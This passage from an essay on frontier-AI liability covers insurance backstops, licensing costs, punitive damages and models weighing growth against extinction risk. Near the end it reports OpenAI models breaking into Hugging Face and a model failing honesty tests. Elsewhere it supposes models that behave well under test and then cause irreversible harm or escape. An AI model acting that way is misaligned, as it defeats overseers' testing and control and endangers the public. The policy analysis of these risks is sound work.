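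*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) sets out the broader objection that public compensation lets companies keep the profits while taxpayers bear the losses, and adds that it could even lead to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. Trout and colleagues respond that taxpayers are already exposed, because no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. If the government agreed in advance to cover losses, it could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

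Charging companies for a government backstop doesn't by itself make them safer. The government used to charge nuclear plants for protection above their private insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that the government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. An owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but running the plant more carefully didn't reduce it.

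### A government fee that follows the risk

Trout wants the government to be the insurer of last resort for frontier AI, covering damage that private insurance could not. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

The firm in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If the government covered the $80 billion that the firm couldn't pay and charged a fee equal to the expected cost, the fee would be $800 million. The $300 million precaution would halve the fee, saving $400 million, and reduce the firm's own expected loss by $100 million, so the firm would buy it. If the fee were flat, the precaution would save the firm only $100 million, and the firm wouldn't buy it.

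The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts every year, including people at the developers. Trout would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, but respondents had predicted that 15% would say so. That answer is twice as common as predicted, so the experts who gave it earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too.

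Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure most respondents are independent experts. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Developers could reveal what their private information implies about the risk without handing over the information itself.

The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong about a new technology. Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods, but a fee based on that measure alone would be the same for two developers with equal adjusted computing power, even if one had spent more on safeguards. For the firm in the example to save $400 million, the survey would have to cover particular safeguards, and officials would have to check that developers had them.

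Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research that developers help choose. Under a formula called quadratic financing, the government adds more money to a project when more developers contribute. The project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $4 million each, the total is (5 × 2)² = 100, or $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that helps the whole industry, but developers could exploit it by secretly funding one another's projects. Trout says both mechanisms need more testing.

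### Harm that nobody can compensate

If an AI system killed most of humanity, neither the developer nor the government could pay for the harm, and there might be no victims left to sue. An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for harm afterward. It concludes that the only workable approach to catastrophic or existential harm is to prevent it through licenses, independent tests and the power to stop dangerous work.

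The piece calls on Congress to require a federal license before any frontier developer sells shares to the public. Officials could order a pause in training, and no contract with a computing supplier could override that order. The license would also require insurance and compensation funds as a remedy for harms that money can repair.

Weil agrees that ordinary damages fail in the worst cases. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where even an insured developer could not pay the damages. But he thinks courts could deter such disasters by acting on smaller accidents that happen first.

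In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that the developer can pay for but that could have been far worse. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make a developer's expected payments roughly equal to the harm it can expect to cause.

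Suppose a developer's work has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If there is also a 5% yearly chance of a related near miss that causes $100 million of damage, then

punitive damages = $1 billion ÷ 0.05 = $20 billion

The developer would face an average cost of $1 billion a year for the catastrophe, even though no court could collect damages for it. A smaller company might not have $20 billion, which is one reason Weil also considers compulsory insurance.

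The award would be 200 times the actual damage. Trout warns that such damages might violate constitutional due process, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. He also doubts that juries could consistently estimate the connection between a near miss and a catastrophe. If awards were that unpredictable, a developer might decide that spending on better lawyers was a safer investment than spending on better safeguards. His risk-based fee would give a clearer signal because the developer would know the amount before training began.

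Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, as Weil conceded in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His answer is to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated when setting punitive damages. He would make the award large if the measures that halved a certain kind of near miss would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and much smaller if they would reduce that risk by only 1%. Better containment might reduce both risks where models escape during experiments, but someone would first have to estimate the relationship, and there are few incidents to learn from.

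A model could behave well in every test and every small deployment, then cause irreversible harm without warning once it gained enough access. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with such uninsurable risks, but he rejects the view that lawsuits should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

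That argument is strongest when a small accident reveals the same weakness that could cause a large one. Without such an accident, a court has no case to act on. A licensing agency would also have to guess how likely the disaster was, but it could refuse permission while it was unsure.

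## The cost of a combined license and the balance between innovation and caution

A regulator that can refuse permission while it is unsure also makes developers wait for its decision. The wait may cost a large developer much more than the insurance and fees that come with a license, while a small developer could be unable to afford the insurance alone.

### One license for two developers

Suppose a license requires every frontier developer to carry a $2 billion liability policy, pay a $5 million fee for each new model and wait three months for a review before release. The developer must also post a $50 million bond to pay for securing or deleting its models and keeping its safety records if it closes. Two developers apply, one with yearly revenue of $20 billion and the other with $100 million. Each expects a new model to add yearly profit equal to a fifth of the company's revenue.

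| Cost in the first year | Large developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | $120 million to $200 million | $120 million to $200 million |
| Application fee | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the bond | $1 million | $7.5 million |
| Three months without the new profit | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Total | About $1.13 billion to $1.21 billion | About $138 million to $218 million |
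| Total as a share of revenue | About 6% | 138% to 218% |

The premium figure again extrapolates from Trout's estimate for smaller policies, 6% to 10% of the limit, to a $2 billion policy. Insurers might charge a higher rate because they dislike such large risks, or a lower one because they are less likely to have to pay out the upper part of a large policy. The bond prices are based on those in Texas, where a financially sound oil company might pay 2% a year and a weak one 15%.

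Insurance costs the large developer 0.6% to 1% of its revenue, and the delay costs it at least five times as much, so it would gain more from a faster review than from cheaper insurance. The reverse is true for the startup, because insurance would cost it 120% to 200% of its revenue.

Some startups can pay more than their revenue suggests. If this one had just raised $2 billion from investors, the premium would use up 6% to 10% of that in a year. Investors might accept the expense if they expected large profits later, but they would put less into a company that had to spend so much before it had many customers. A startup that couldn't raise the money would have to sell itself to a larger developer, build on someone else's model or move abroad.

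### Cover that rises with size

Lawmakers could reduce the startup's bill by tying the required cover to computing power or to how widely customers use a model. Suppose the startup trains with a tenth of the large developer's computing power and its models get 1/200 as much use.

| Rule | Startup's cover | Yearly premium | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cover for everyone | $2 billion | $120 million to $200 million | 120% to 200% |
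| Proportional to computing power | $200 million | $12 million to $20 million | 12% to 20% |
| Proportional to use | $10 million | $0.6 million to $1 million | 0.6% to 1% |

Under the last rule, both companies pay the same share of revenue. But it would leave only $10 million of insurance for the victims if thieves stole the startup's model, and the damage from a stolen model depends little on how many customers it had. Computing power is a better guide to what a thief could do with the model, though an imperfect one. A law could set the basic amount by computing power, add to it as use grows, and require a higher minimum for any model that tests show to be dangerous.

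Inspection costs would not shrink in proportion to small developers' premiums. If a thorough inspection costs $3 million, no insurer will carry one out for a $1 million premium. The regulator would have to inspect small developers itself, or accept that their insurers know little about them.

Keeping a startup out also costs its potential customers money. Suppose businesses spend $40 billion a year on frontier models and the startup would lower prices by 5%. Its entry would save them $2 billion a year, at least ten times the premium that kept it out. But if the startup also added a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would also be $2 billion a year, and its entry would bring no net gain.

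A license that left fewer companies might also improve safety by easing the race for market share that worries Trout, although the remaining companies could still race one another. He also mentions an argument that insurance helps competition, because small companies find it harder than large ones to spread their own risks. That argument is persuasive only if small companies can afford the policy.

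### The break-even point for a review

The large developer's profit is only part of what society loses by waiting. Suppose its new model would bring everyone together $50 billion of benefits a year. If a three-month review forfeits a quarter of that, it costs $12.5 billion. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how far it lowers the chance of a disaster:

break-even reduction = cost of delay ÷ size of the loss

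For a possible loss of $1 trillion, the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 1.25 percentage points, for example from 3% to 1.75%. If the chance was below 1.25% to begin with, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

That calculation assumes that the benefits of those three months are lost, but often they would only be delayed. If the model would be useful for five years whenever it came out, its benefits would be worth about $227 billion today, discounted at 4% a year. Starting three months late would reduce that value by 1%. Customers can also use older models in the meantime, so they may lose only the new model's improvements during the delay.

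| What happens to the benefits | Cost of a three-month review | Break-even reduction in the chance of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Society loses a quarter of a year's benefits | $12.5 billion | 1.25 percentage points |
| Society loses them, but older models supply $35 billion of the $50 billion | $3.75 billion | 0.375 percentage points |
| Five years of benefits start three months late | $2.3 billion | 0.23 percentage points |

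Some benefits are lost if they are delayed, such as a cure that arrives after a patient has died during the review. The first row also applies to a model that will be replaced on a fixed date, because the delay leaves it with three fewer months of use.

Waiting is more attractive when the harm would be irreversible. If officials could withdraw a model soon after the first damage, limiting the loss to $100 billion, a $12.5 billion review would have to lower the chance of that loss by 12.5 percentage points to justify its cost. Releasing the model and watching it closely would usually be better. But nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so wrongly allowing publication would put the whole $1 trillion at risk. A regulator that wrongly delays publication can still approve it three months later.

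The value of the review also depends on how many dangerous models it catches. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion loss, and three months of tests would catch half of the models that would cause it. The tests would then avoid $10 billion of expected harm, which is more than the $2.3 billion cost if the delay only postpones benefits but less than the $12.5 billion cost if those benefits are lost. If the tests also had a 5% chance of permanently blocking a safe model worth $227 billion, these false alarms would cost society about another $11 billion on average. Letting developers fix a problem and apply again would avoid much of that cost.

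A developer that would lose $20 billion in a disaster, and for which the review costs $1 billion, comes out ahead by waiting only if the review lowers the chance of disaster by at least 5 percentage points. Adding a $2 billion insurance policy with a premium that tracks the risk lowers this threshold to about 4.5 points, still far above society's break-even point in any row of the table. A policy of that size would therefore not be enough to make the developer wait voluntarily, and the license would have to require the wait.

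A faster review that was equally thorough would benefit both society and the developer. If spending another $50 million on staff cut the wait from three months to two, the developer would gain about $333 million and society would save about $4.2 billion, assuming the benefits would otherwise be lost. The developer could pay for the extra staff and still be better off. Drug companies made the same bargain when they agreed to pay user fees.

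### Learning before adopting

Break-even calculations treat one review at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove dangerous. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, and people become more confident as years pass without one. If it does come, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. The harm is greater the more capable the technology has become. An industry should adopt it when

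extra output now > μ · λ · η · L

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, η is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and L is the long-run loss if it can't.

In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because L is larger. In an industry where the harm would be three times its output, L starts at about 193 times yearly output with the lower growth rate and about 1,050 times with the higher one. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, which barely offsets harm that grows by 3.8% a year, so losses in the far future dominate the decision.

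The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason for faster adoption.

In the same example, twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 8%, but three months lower it only to 19.8%. A license that made developers wait without testing anything would therefore gain almost nothing. The model assumes that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach society how to use it safely, which would favor experiments in a few industries, or might increase the danger.

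In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but officials would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which industries with little potential for harm adopt freely and the others wait. A license that approved an AI model one use at a time, as the FDA does with drugs, could work similarly.

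### How much danger growth is worth

Acemoglu and Lensman measure everything in money, but money may not capture the risk of human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth directly against that risk. In his simpler model, AI raises income by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

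For an average American, the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and the left side eventually reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and people should stop using AI at once.

In the model, how long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as they get richer. Economists measure this with γ, which is higher when the benefit falls faster. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in income and a 4% chance of extinction.

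In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. If AI did nothing for health, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2. The table also shows how hard it is to act on experts' estimates. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He may not mean extinction, but if he does, his figure is about five times the 4.9% limit and just below the 29% limit.

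Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between accepting a risk and giving up AI. They don't justify skipping a short review that would make AI safer, and Jones says that delay may be best while people can still lower the risk. An online essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to his model. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is better under some assumptions.

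If AI could halve a 1% yearly death rate, it would save one person in 200 each year, so a three-month delay for review would lose one person in 800, or 0.125% of the population. Counting only lives, the delay would still save more than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons that if people value their lives at $10 million each, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them. In most of the cases he models, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce existential risk from AI, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than a thousand times the large developer's premium. The argument holds only if the spending reduces the risk.

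### Taxes, tests and approval

Neither of these models explains why a government should require approval instead of making developers pay for harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives one reason, which is that developers may be more optimistic than the public. If both agree about the danger, a tax equal to the damage a model actually causes leads the developer to make the right decisions. Strict liability would work the same way. But suppose the public expects $1 billion of harm from a model that would bring $500 million of benefits, while the developer expects only $200 million of harm. The developer expects to gain $300 million after tax, so it releases the model.

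A regulator could charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To get every decision right, it would still have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, which it can't see and the developer has reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that, if the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator first limit the release to a set number of users, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal.

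A larger test is more likely to reveal a danger, but each additional user adds less information and may be harmed. Suppose a test on a million users would certainly reveal the danger. Under one version of the paper's formula, 250,000 users would give a 50% chance of revealing it and 10,000 would give a 10% chance. An optimistic developer underestimates the harm from testing, so it would choose too large a test.

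In this model, the regulator can still prevent a harmful full release by taxing away all the revenue. But one tax rate can't produce the right size of initial test for developers with different beliefs. This supports combining the two tools in a license. A premium based on an independent insurer's estimate could discourage a bad release, while the regulator limited how many people took part in the test.

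The two steps work only if the first is reversible. When a release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator approve the model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. They also assume that the regulator's beliefs are the right standard for judging the result and that it reads the tests correctly. If a regulator exaggerated the danger, it would block good models, and this would count as a success in their calculation. They mention the risks of industry influence and high compliance costs but leave both out of the calculation.

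In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither testing nor approval was enough alone, and that cheap compulsory tests combined with liability came close to the best result. The 2026 version instead favors tests followed by approval. Both versions support testing, but lawmakers should be wary of choosing between liability and approval based on one model.

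### Speed, rivals and caution

One argument for releasing AI quickly is that people learn from using it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only suitable way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn." They also describe research in which society learns about a technology by using it, which can justify faster adoption as long as the adoption is reversible. Millions of users will find faults that a laboratory misses. If those faults are small and the developer can fix them, an early release may bring benefits sooner and make later models safer.

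If an American developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, a three-month review halves its lead in products on sale. Its lead in research may shrink less, because it can keep training while officials review the finished model. A license that also delayed training would shrink its lead further. But the security rules in a license could protect the lead, since a foreign rival that stole the model would catch up immediately.

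*Common Dreams* answers that fear of rivals is a collective-action problem, and that governments solve such problems with enforceable agreements. It points out that a few factories make the most advanced chips and that frontier training needs huge data centers, which would help inspectors check that both sides comply. An agreement is therefore possible, but none exists yet.

One argument for caution is that releasing a model early may hurt third parties. Learning from mistakes is also a poor plan when one mistake could be permanent. And if caution only postpones the benefits of a safe model, a small reduction in risk is enough to justify the wait.

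Developers also face financial pressure not to stop. *Common Dreams* cites a report that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, with about 80% of it non-cancellable. Mowshowitz later counted roughly $800 billion. Even on the lower figure, the non-cancellable payments would average about $41 billion a year, or about $10 billion during a three-month pause. The company could use some of the computers to serve customers, so a pause in training would not waste the whole sum. Still, a manager who wanted to delay a model would have to account for the cost of any idle machines.

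Speed is therefore better justified than caution when a developer keeps a model on its own servers and can switch it off, provided that the model's likely failures are small. The reverse is true if the weights are published, or if the model could escape or help someone build a biological weapon. A single waiting period for all models would be too long for the first group and might be too short for the second.

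### Why OpenAI delayed its own models

OpenAI accepted several delays in 2026 that no license required. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also paused certain training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

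The company also slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing a model's release for that reason. In September, OpenAI canceled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026).

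OpenAI said its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites an estimate from outside experts that just the computing used to investigate the breach cost $4 million to $15 million. The delayed research and products probably cost much more. Two weeks without the new model's profit would cost the hypothetical large developer about $154 million.

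A company can have good reason to pay for a pause. If a second breach would reduce its value by $50 billion, a $154 million pause is worth the cost once it lowers the chance of that breach by about 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI also limited the cost by continuing smaller training runs and work on products. A regulator could limit the cost in the same way by suspending only the dangerous activity instead of closing the whole company.

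These delays show that a developer near the front of the race can stop for a while and that failed tests can change its plans. They are weaker evidence that developers will stop whenever they should. The training pause followed a public accident, and OpenAI chose both its length and the conditions for ending it. Axios also reports that in February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, citing what happens when one developer pauses and others don't. A license would make domestic rivals meet the same conditions, so a developer that stopped to meet them would lose less ground.
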